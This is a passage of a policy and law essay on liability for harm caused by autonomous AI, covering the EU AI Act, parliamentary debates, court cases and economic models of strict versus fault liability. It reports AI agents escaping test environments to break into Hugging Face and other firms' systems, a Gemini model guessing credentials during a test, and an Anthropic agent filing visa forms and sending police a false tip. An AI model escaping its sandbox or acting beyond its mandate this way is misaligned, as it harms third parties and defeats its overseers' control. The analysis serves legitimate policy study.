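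Shavell's tests give good reason to regulate frontier developers, especially to prevent catastrophes, but little reason to rely on regulation alone, because liability can influence a wealthy developer that harms an identifiable business. Opponents of new rules can reply that such a developer already faces liability. The strength of that reply depends on how often existing law would make the developer pay, since a claim that fails for lack of proof, or because the loss is purely economic, deters no more than a claim that nobody brings.

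### What the AI Act requires so far

The EU says the AI Act is powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Only part of the act applies so far. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

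| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | extra bans from the 2026 amendments; transparency duties for some older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 (delayed) | rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education |
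| 2 August 2028 (delayed) | rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delays affect case A because the delivery robot, if it is high-risk at all, is probably high-risk as a regulated product, and those rules will not apply to it until August 2028. The purchasing agent in case B is probably not high-risk, but the act may already cover the general-purpose model inside it. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a code of practice that commits them to report cyber incidents and reassess risks after serious ones.

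Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information from providers, fine them, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, says that the office can also obtain access to a model, run independent evaluations and require safeguards, but that it needs more money, expertise and political backing. The office's first formal requests for information covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients.

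### The European Parliament debate of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, a debate in Strasbourg on global AI governance turned into an argument about liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable.

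Her comparison leaves out the new EU product liability rules, which treat defective software much like a defective charger. Those rules cover injury and property damage, but an agent may cause only financial loss, which they do not cover.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" by demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). But Kokalari had jointly led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, which delayed a central part of the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, answered that agents escaping their test environments were a reason to strengthen safeguards.

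The centre-right was divided. Axel Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing and liability requirements. Outside Parliament, OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the withdrawal by citing national governments' reluctance. According to Soares, he added that the AI Act and the revised product liability directive covered "certain aspects" of liability, a more modest claim than Kokalari's.

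Virkkunen said on 9 October that the AI Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Kokalari reaches much the same conclusion but sees more regulation as a burden on European developers, while Virkkunen argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

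### The American version

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, although senators have discussed a much narrower law. Under the draft that Stan describes, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the negotiations, but they had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

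The duty of care would help victims only if they could sue for a breach. If only the government could enforce it, the draft would be safety regulation that uses a term from tort law. The override of state AI laws could matter even more, because American negligence and product liability are mostly state law. A broad override might remove claims that victims have today, while one limited to statutes written specifically for AI would not affect those claims.

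Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Trump administration would not give AI labs a liability shield, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for an incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and said that labs could slow down whenever they wanted. President Trump has also claimed that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. Bessent's refusal leaves victims with only the claims, if any, that existing law already gives them.

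### Fines do not compensate victims

Benifei objects to relying on the AI Act mainly because a fine can punish a violation without compensating anyone. If the AI Office fined the developer in case B, the firm that lost two days of sales would receive none of the money. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* adds that even a safely designed system can cause harm, and that the small businesses and citizens who adopt AI bear most of the risk.

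Safety regulation can help victims in court, which gives opponents of new liability rules a partial answer. Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence, though compliance does not by itself excuse a defendant. In Europe, a breach of the AI Act could trigger the presumption of a defect under the new product rules. The pedestrian in case A could use this only after the act's rules for high-risk products begin to apply in 2028. The firm in case B might already be able to show that the model's developer neglected its duty to assess the risk of losing control. That would be good evidence of carelessness, but it would not make the lost sales recoverable.

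### Harm during testing

The incidents of 2026 exposed another weakness in relying on the AI Act, because experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still in testing. In Google's case, a Gemini model in a cybersecurity test entered the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing credentials, which it treated as allowed in the test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said the act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the same question about models in testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

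The Commission's position that the duties cover a model's whole life only partly addresses this. A developer may have to manage risks during training, but withdrawing a model from the market achieves little if nobody can buy it yet. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also shut down one model and continue with another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

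Negligence law applies more easily than product liability to harm caused during testing, because a developer can be careless with a model it never sells. This supports the claim that old principles can cover new machines. Product liability is less certain because, as Gori notes, the manufacturer may argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If that argument succeeds, someone harmed by an escaped test agent would have to prove carelessness, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own test logs.

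## Do existing rules leave victims unpaid?

Supporters of new liability rules assume that existing rules will leave many victims of autonomous systems without compensation, and opponents doubt it. Since 2018, cars, chatbots and software agents have caused enough harm to test that assumption against real cases. Most of the cases are American, and similar victims in Europe would often find it harder to sue, because American claimants have better access to a defendant's documents and can often hire a lawyer who is paid a share of the winnings instead of a fee.

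### Three car accidents

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but according to the police she was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

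Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Vasquez worked for Uber, so a court could have held the company vicariously liable for her inattention, regardless of any fault in the software.

The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. The safety board had named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly. Investigators could explain the software's failure second by second and found several humans at fault, so this was not the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described. Vasquez's defenders complain that too much of the blame fell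 on the person with the least power to change the system.

The victims in *Benavides v. Tesla* waited much longer for a result. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. After settling with McGee, her family and Angulo pursued Tesla for a defective design and for failing to warn drivers of Autopilot's limits. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

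On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the harm at $129 million and put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Almost seven years after the crash, the victims were still waiting for Tesla's money.

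The claimants also nearly lacked important evidence. Tesla said it could not find the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. According to The Washington Post, the claimants hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the collision. Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had hidden the data on purpose. A family that could not afford such an expert would have had a weaker case at trial.

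In Florida, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault, and McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million. His settlement is confidential, but few private drivers could pay more than a small fraction of that. In many European countries every liable party owes the whole sum, and under that rule the victims could have collected the rest from Tesla.

Both of these cars had a plainly careless human driver. An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 is closer to case A. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The human driver fled and the police did not find them, so the woman had no driver to sue, but Fortune reported the following May that Cruise had settled with her for between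 $8 million and $12 million.

### Chatbots in court

The best-known chatbot case concerns a very small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

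Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, fifteen months after Moffatt bought his ticket, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$651 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.

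Moffatt's loss was purely economic, as was the firm's in case B, where that would probably defeat the claim. Moffatt could recover because he was a customer relying on what the airline told him, a relationship that gave the airline a duty to take care that its statements were accurate. The firm in case B had no dealings with the company whose agent shut down its ordering system.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She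 held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. The company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed the distinction between design and ideas.

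Courts may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from California, are suing OpenAI over his suicide, claiming strict liability and negligence for both defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped several other lawsuits against OpenAI under the heading *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The heading is only an administrative label, so OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT is not a product.

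### The money left at Character.AI

Families who had not settled with Character Technologies faced a different problem when the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNN, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits were only part of its financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company cited its high costs as well as possible liabilities from litigation. It spent $56.1 million on computing alone in the first eight months of the year, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

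The company asked the court for permission to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Under such an order, people with claims against the old company generally cannot pursue the buyer and must share the proceeds with the other creditors. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

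The cash from the two deals is $44.7 million, before the company's other creditors take their share. For comparison, the Benavides jury valued Dillon Angulo's injuries alone at $70 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes private lawsuits and state investigations as still open. Nobody yet knows how much the families behind those lawsuits will get, but they may recover more than the sale price suggests if the company was insured or if they can also hold Google liable, as Garcia tried to do.

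### Agents inside other companies' systems

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

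These intrusions resemble case B, except that the developer was running the agents itself, so the defendant is easy to identify. But Hugging Face is not known to have claimed damages, and the first lawsuit came from a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST is seeking court orders against further intrusions but no damages. LASST had to show an injury of its own to bring the case, and it pointed to the dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing regulators and the public. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

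LASST relies on the California law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's effect is narrower than suggested by the phrase "simple but powerful guardrail" in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Claimants must also still prove everything they had to prove before.

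LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to people who access a system "knowingly" and without permission. OpenAI can say that it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face reported it. LASST answers that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the court finds such general knowledge insufficient, no one will be liable under that statute for an intrusion that would be unlawful if a human hacker had carried it out. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the law compensates a stranger for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion.

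California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for misleading the public and for creating a public nuisance, a wrong against the community at large. Bonta argues that the agents' autonomy does not make the case unusual. In his complaint, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Negligence law has always examined human decisions of this kind. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

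Even if Bonta wins, Hugging Face will probably receive nothing, because none of the remedies the state is seeking is designed to pay a business for its repairs. The state is asking for court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits and the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly.

The evidence in this dispute is unusually good, because OpenAI and the research group METR both published reports on the attack, and LASST drew on them heavily. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI companies' extensive records to be used as evidence in countless court cases. But a claimant must first obtain those records. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A small firm in the position described in case B can expect more difficulty than a state government, which has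 legal power to demand evidence.

### Anthropic's disclosures and its warning to investors

Anthropic's incidents were stranger and did less damage. On 9 October 2026 it disclosed that an internal research agent had tried to fill in several American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The forms were incomplete, so officials never processed them, and the police treated the tip as spam. Kahn notes that Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents while searching old logs.

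The White House responded by ordering Anthropic and other frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to a binding demand on the AI labs. For a business that only needs its systems restored, help with repairs may be more useful than a right to sue. But as Kahn describes it, the order does not provide compensation for lost sales, and Congress has not yet passed any of the liability bills that the incidents prompted.

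According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that legal responsibility for the agents' actions was uncertain. The company was also unsure how far its contracts would protect it. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, concluded that the law had no clear answer to that question.

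A prospectus is weak evidence about the law, since companies list every risk they can think of to avoid later complaints from investors. The direction of the warning is more informative, because Anthropic was worried about owing too much and so evidently does not count on its agents' autonomy to shield it from claims. Uncertainty still hurts victims, because a claimant who might lose will accept a lower settlement.

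### Sorting the cases by gap

Sorted by the three kinds of liability gap (nobody liable, no proof, no money), the cases look like this:

| Case | Who paid or faced a claim | Time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Uber paid; the safety driver was the only person prosecuted | under two weeks to settle | none known |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | the driver settled; Tesla is contesting the verdict | six years to a verdict | inability to pay, for most of the driver's share; a near miss on proof |
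| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise paid | about seven months at most | none known |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Air Canada was ordered to pay | fifteen months | none |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | the defendants settled | nearly two years from the death | none known for Garcia; probable inability to pay for later claimants |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI, sued by a non-profit and a state | undecided | possibly nobody liable under the hacking law |
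| Anthropic's visa forms and police tip | no known claim | found after months | none shown, as there was little to compensate |

No court in these cases has found that a victim must go unpaid because a machine acted on its own, though the Hugging Face litigation could still produce that result under at least one statute. Lack of proof nearly became an obstacle once, in *Benavides*. Lack of money is the best-supported reason that victims may go unpaid, with a probable shortfall in *Benavides* and another developing at Character Technologies. This is a problem for supporters of electronic persons, because these victims already had someone to sue and lacked only the money.

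None of the seven cases involves a victim with no human being or company to sue. The party that owed compensation was a well-known car company, airline or AI developer, although Parliament had predicted in 2017 that traditional rules would fail because victims could not identify that party. The defendant in *Moffatt*, which lost, was the only one that came close to arguing that its software should be responsible for its own actions.

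The sample is biased, though, because a lawsuit needs a defendant. People who cannot find one do not appear in court records, and journalists rarely hear of them. The seven prominent cases show that existing law can cope when the defendant is identifiable, but they are much weaker evidence about how many victims never find anyone to sue.

### Harms that never reach a court

Some victims do not know that anything happened. Xinhua reports that, according to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody, but outsiders cannot check because the developer holds the logs. California already requires large AI companies to tell state regulators within 15 days when unauthorised access to a model or loss of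 control over it causes injury or damage, and within 24 hours if lives are at risk (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that overlooks an incident for months, as Anthropic did, cannot meet these deadlines.

Other victims know they were harmed but not by whom. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their records and contact the organisations whose systems their agents had entered. Someone running an open model anonymously will not do that, and the victim may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent was responsible. These are the cases most likely to leave a victim with no one to sue. Making the agent a legal person would not help, since the victim would still not know which agent to sue. A compulsory register of agents might help, but the people most likely to cause such harm would probably not register.

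Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the settlements fully compensated Herzberg's family or Megan Garcia, or what they gave up to avoid a trial. Defendants also have good reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, which keeps judges from ruling on them. The *Garcia* lawsuit was settled after about fifteen months, so no appeal court will decide in that case whether a chatbot is a product.

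Finally, many losses are too small to pursue. Character Technologies has told the bankruptcy court that its 163 million users are not creditors and need no notice by post (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A user with a modest claim might therefore learn of the case from a blog post or not at all. Moffatt could pursue C$651 because British Columbia has an online tribunal that charged him C$125 and did not require a lawyer. If suing the airline had cost more than the fare, he would probably have given up.

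## Which rule makes developers take more care?

A developer has a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents if it expects victims to sue and win. Economists compare liability rules mainly by this effect. Most start from the comparison in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which others have since adapted to robots, automated vehicles and AI models. They disagree about the best rule largely because they make different assumptions about what courts, customers and victims know and can do.

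### The choice of care

As in Shavell's model of liability and regulation, a developer spends *x* on safety, and an accident, which has probability *p(x)*, causes strangers a loss of *L*. Society does best when the sum of safety spending and expected loss, *x + p(x)L*, is as small as possible.

Under strict liability the developer pays *L* after every accident, so its expected cost is also *x + p(x)L*. It therefore chooses the best level of care without a court having to work out what that level is. Under fault liability the court sets a standard of care, *s*, and the developer pays for an accident only if it spent less than *s* on care. If the court sets *s* at the best level, the cheapest choice for the developer is to spend exactly *s*.

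In the following invented example, an accident would cause a loss of €50 million, the developer has three options, and the court's standard is €1 million of safety spending (amounts in millions of euros):

| Safety spending | Chance of the loss | Expected harm | Total, which is also the developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
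| 1 | 4% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Both rules lead the developer to spend €1 million on care. Raising that to €3 million would reduce the expected harm by only €0.5 million, so a rule that induced the most care possible would waste money. The rules differ in who bears the remaining €2 million of expected harm, which falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under fault liability.

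The tie holds only if the developer knows the probabilities, can pay €50 million, and treats a 4% chance of losing that sum as a cost of €2 million. It also requires that victims always sue and prove their case, that the courts cost nothing to run, and that the law compensates the whole loss. If the €50 million were lost sales, as in case B, and national law did not compensate strangers for pure economic loss, the developer would owe nothing under either rule and would have no reason to spend anything.

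### When proof is imperfect

Suppose that under strict liability victims succeed in only a proportion *q* of cases. Spending nothing on safety then costs the developer €5*q* million, and spending €1 million on it costs €(1 + 2*q*) million in total. The safety work reduces damages by €3*q* million, which covers the €1 million only if victims succeed at least a third of the time.

A fault rule can work with a lower success rate than strict liability. If courts catch a careless developer with probability *d*, spending nothing has an expected cost of €5*d* million, while meeting the standard costs €1 million, so catching one careless developer in five is enough. The threshold is lower because meeting the standard removes the whole threat of damages, whereas under strict liability the same spending only reduces that threat.

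Fault liability isn't necessarily better when evidence is poor, because a fault claimant must prove carelessness as well as causation. If half of victims can prove causation, strict liability makes the developer in the example take care, but fault liability does so only if at least two in five of those victims can also prove carelessness. If only 30% can prove causation, strict liability no longer makes the developer take care, and fault liability does so only if at least two-thirds of those victims can also prove carelessness. Access to evidence therefore affects safety as well as compensation. A disclosure rule that raised the chance of catching a careless developer from 15% to 25% would lead this developer to spend €1 million on care instead of nothing.

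The one-in-five figure also holds only if courts set the standard correctly. A court unaware of the precaution might require nothing, and the developer would then spend nothing. An excessive standard of €3 million would not necessarily make the developer overspend. If courts caught every breach, complying would cost €3 million, the same as spending €1 million and paying €2 million in expected damages. If they missed some, breaching the standard would be cheaper. As Shavell notes, developers who find it cheaper to breach an excessive standard are in effect under strict liability. Courts can also mistake careful developers for careless ones. If a careful developer wrongly loses a fifth of its cases, meeting the €1 million standard costs it €1.4 million including expected damages, and courts must catch 28% of careless developers instead of 20%.

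Developers can influence these probabilities. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, finds that the best liability rule depends on what the record of an event can prove. It may be strict liability, negligence, no liability or a safe harbour that protects defendants who took set steps. Since the developer designs the system, it can also design that record, a practice Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design". In the example, a developer that could cut its chance of being caught from 50% to 15% by keeping fewer logs would no longer find the safety work worthwhile. The EU's new product rules remove some of that advantage, because a robot without a legally required data logger is presumed defective.

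### How much risky activity takes place

Developers affect safety through the number of robots they deploy as well as the care they take. Twice as many robots, built with the same care, will injure about twice as many people. Shavell's main result in 1980 was that, in the ideal case, strict liability leads to the right amount of activity, while fault liability leads to too much.

In a simple version of the model, the developer makes *n* deployments, which are worth *b(n)* in total before safety costs and accidents. Society gains *b(n) − n(x + p(x)L)*. Under strict liability, the developer's profit equals society's gain, so the developer stops when another deployment would be worth less than *x + p(x)L*. Under fault liability, the developer spends *s* on each deployment and owes no damages, so its profit is *b(n) − ns* and it continues until another deployment would be worth less than *s*.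 In the example, the developer should stop when another deployment would be worth less than €3 million, but under fault liability it continues until another would be worth less than €1 million.

Suppose a deployment is worth €2.5 million to the developer before safety costs. Under fault liability, the developer spends €1 million on safety, owes nothing for accidents and expects a profit of €1.5 million, so it goes ahead. The victims expect to lose €2 million, which leaves society €0.5 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victims, so it would expect to lose €0.5 million and would cancel the deployment.

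When the injurer sells something, prices have the same effect. Shavell gives the example of taxis that sometimes hit pedestrians. If careful taxi firms owe nothing, competition keeps fares below the full cost of a ride, so people take too many rides. For the same reason, grocery deliveries by robot would be too cheap and too frequent.

The advantage of strict liability shrinks when proof is imperfect. The developer of the €2.5 million deployment would take care if victims succeeded at least one-third of the time, but would cancel the deployment only if they succeeded at least three-quarters of the time. Courts applying a fault rule can also reduce activity indirectly. Shavell shows that they should generally demand more care than would otherwise be best, because the extra cost discourages some deployments. The difference between the rules would nearly disappear if courts called a deployment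 careless whenever its risks outweighed its benefits, but Shavell assumes they judge only how carefully someone acts.

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) rejects the American rule that strict liability applies to a dangerous activity only if it is uncommon. His earlier model supports this view, since its results don't depend on how many others carry on the same activity. An agent that thousands of businesses deploy can leave far more uncompensated harm than one used by a single laboratory.

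The best reply in defense of fault liability is that strict liability can prevent useful deployments when the developer can't charge for all the benefits. Suppose the €2.5 million deployment also gives other people €1 million of free benefits, perhaps because researchers build on it. Society would now gain €0.5 million, but strict liability would still lead the developer to cancel. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models partly because of such external benefits. The argument is strong for a model that many people use without paying its full value, but weaker for a delivery robot whose benefits go almost entirely to the retailer and its customers.

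Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, considers the cost of insuring potential victims against injury, which the basic model leaves out. If strict liability raised that cost by more than the added safety was worth, potential victims could end up worse off even if accidents became rarer.

### Safety research that courts cannot judge

In a negligence case, a court relies heavily on industry standards, custom and expert opinion, according to Lawfare. A court can decide whether a haulage company should have replaced worn brakes, because thousands of companies replace brakes and experts agree on when to do it. But the best precaution for a frontier model may be a technique that nobody has invented yet, and no custom requires a developer to invent it.

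An essay in Noema describes a developer that does all the standard fine-tuning, adversarial testing and evaluation before releasing a model. If someone then gets round the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam, the developer is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. In the liability model, the court can set *s* only at the level of established practice. Strict liability rewards research beyond that level because any reduction in accidents saves the developer money.

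In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue reaches a similar conclusion for some uses of AI. He argues that, under suitable conditions, making businesses pay for harm even when they are not at fault gives them a stronger incentive to innovate to improve safety than negligence does. For financial and legal AI, he would mostly keep existing law but apply strict liability to failures to carry out instructions.

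Developers also have to find out how dangerous their systems are. Suppose the 10% risk in the example is an average across models, where one in five has a flaw that causes the €50 million loss half the time and the rest are safe. A test that finds the flaw costs €0.5 million, and repairing a flawed model costs €2 million. Testing every model and repairing the flawed ones costs an average of €0.9 million per model. Repairing every model without testing would cost €2 million per model, and doing nothing would cause an expected €5 million of harm per model.

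Under strict liability the developer runs the test, because it would otherwise bear the €5 million. Under fault liability, whether it runs the test depends on what the court counts as careless. If the court penalises only a failure to repair known flaws, the developer saves money by not looking. If the court also asks whether a reasonable developer would have run the test, the developer will run it. But the judge has to know that the test exists, what it costs and how often it finds anything, which is easier for established tests than for new ones. For example, an outside judge would have had trouble saying when Anthropic should have looked for its agent's false police tip.

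### Victims and users who can prevent harm

The discussion so far applies when only the developer can prevent the accident. But victims can sometimes prevent it too, as when pedestrians look up from their phones or firms secure their ordering systems. If victims could always recover their whole loss, they would have no financial reason to take such precautions. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing, or comparative negligence, under which the victim recovers less.

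These defences can induce care on both sides, but Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can also give both sides the right level of activity. For the developer to deploy the right number of robots and pedestrians to walk the right amount, each would have to bear the whole loss from every accident, and a payment from one to the other only shifts the loss between them. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. In case A that is plainly the retailer's, since few people would want injury law to discourage walking.

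Users raise a different problem, because they can often check what an AI system produces but can't see how much work the developer put into making the system accurate. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, who uses an AI system to decide whether to do something that might harm others. The system's advice is correct when it is reliable and correct half the time when it hallucinates, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time is right 90% of the time. The user can spend resources checking the output and will catch some of the hallucinations. The developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but the user cannot observe that investment.

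Making the user liable gives them the right incentives to check and to decide when to go ahead, but gives the developer no reason to improve accuracy. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the user checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is better only when checking is essential, so the right rule can shift to developer liability as AI becomes accurate enough to do without checking. They also consider making the developer liable unless the user failed to check. This leaves even fewer cases where the user should be solely liable, but courts must be able to tell whether the user checked.

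They also find, less intuitively, that better underlying technology can make matters worse if users stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Making the developer liable can also reduce the use of AI, because users expect that they will check less, and they fear for their reputations if something goes wrong.

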